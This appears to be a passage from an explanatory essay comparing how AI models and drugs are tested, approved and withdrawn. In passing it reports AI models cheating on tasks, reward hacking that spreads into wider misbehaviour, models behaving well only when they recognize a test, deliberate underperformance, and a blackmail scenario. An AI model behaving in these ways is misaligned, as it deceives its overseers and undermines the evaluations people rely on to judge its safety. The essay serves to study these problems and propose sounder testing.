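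Public comparisons of models can help. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The title implies that minor cheating is a surrogate for behavior when more is at stake.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned shortcuts on coding tasks later misbehaved on unrelated tests. This is some evidence that a low cheating rate is a sign of good behavior elsewhere. But it will become a weaker sign if developers train their models on tasks like those in a public comparison.

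A company can stop offering an AI model that runs on its own computers. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, but no US regulator has a comparable general power over advanced AI models. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the company if it refuses.

### Where AI models differ from drugs

Companies replace AI models much faster than they replace drugs. TNW wrote about Astra in September 2026, and by early December Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. A confirmatory study that took the three years typical for cancer drugs would often report on an AI model that few people still used. Engels and Nanda found that a model can pass on habits through the training examples it writes, so the results could still matter. Withdrawing the older model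 would not remove any habits its successors had picked up from it.

A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can download them and run the model privately. The closest parallel in medicine is a gene therapy such as Elevidys, which doctors cannot take back once a patient has received it. If testing after release reveals a danger, developers can warn people about it but can't remove it, so they need stronger evidence before release.

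A model may also recognize that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it recognizes a test, repeating the test will not reveal the problem. Drug researchers give some patients a placebo so that nobody's expectations affect the result, and AI researchers need something similar. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models had not read about it. Google's safety report covers both a model's awareness of tests and deliberate underperformance on them.

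The great advantage of AI tests is how easily researchers can repeat them. If a model never misbehaves in 10,000 independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. Few drug trials could bound a failure rate that tightly. But the same ease of testing also helps developers select models by their test results or train on those results, which makes the score a less reliable measure of safety. Developers can keep the advantage and avoid this problem if they write new tests for each model and keep them from the people and AI agents who train it.
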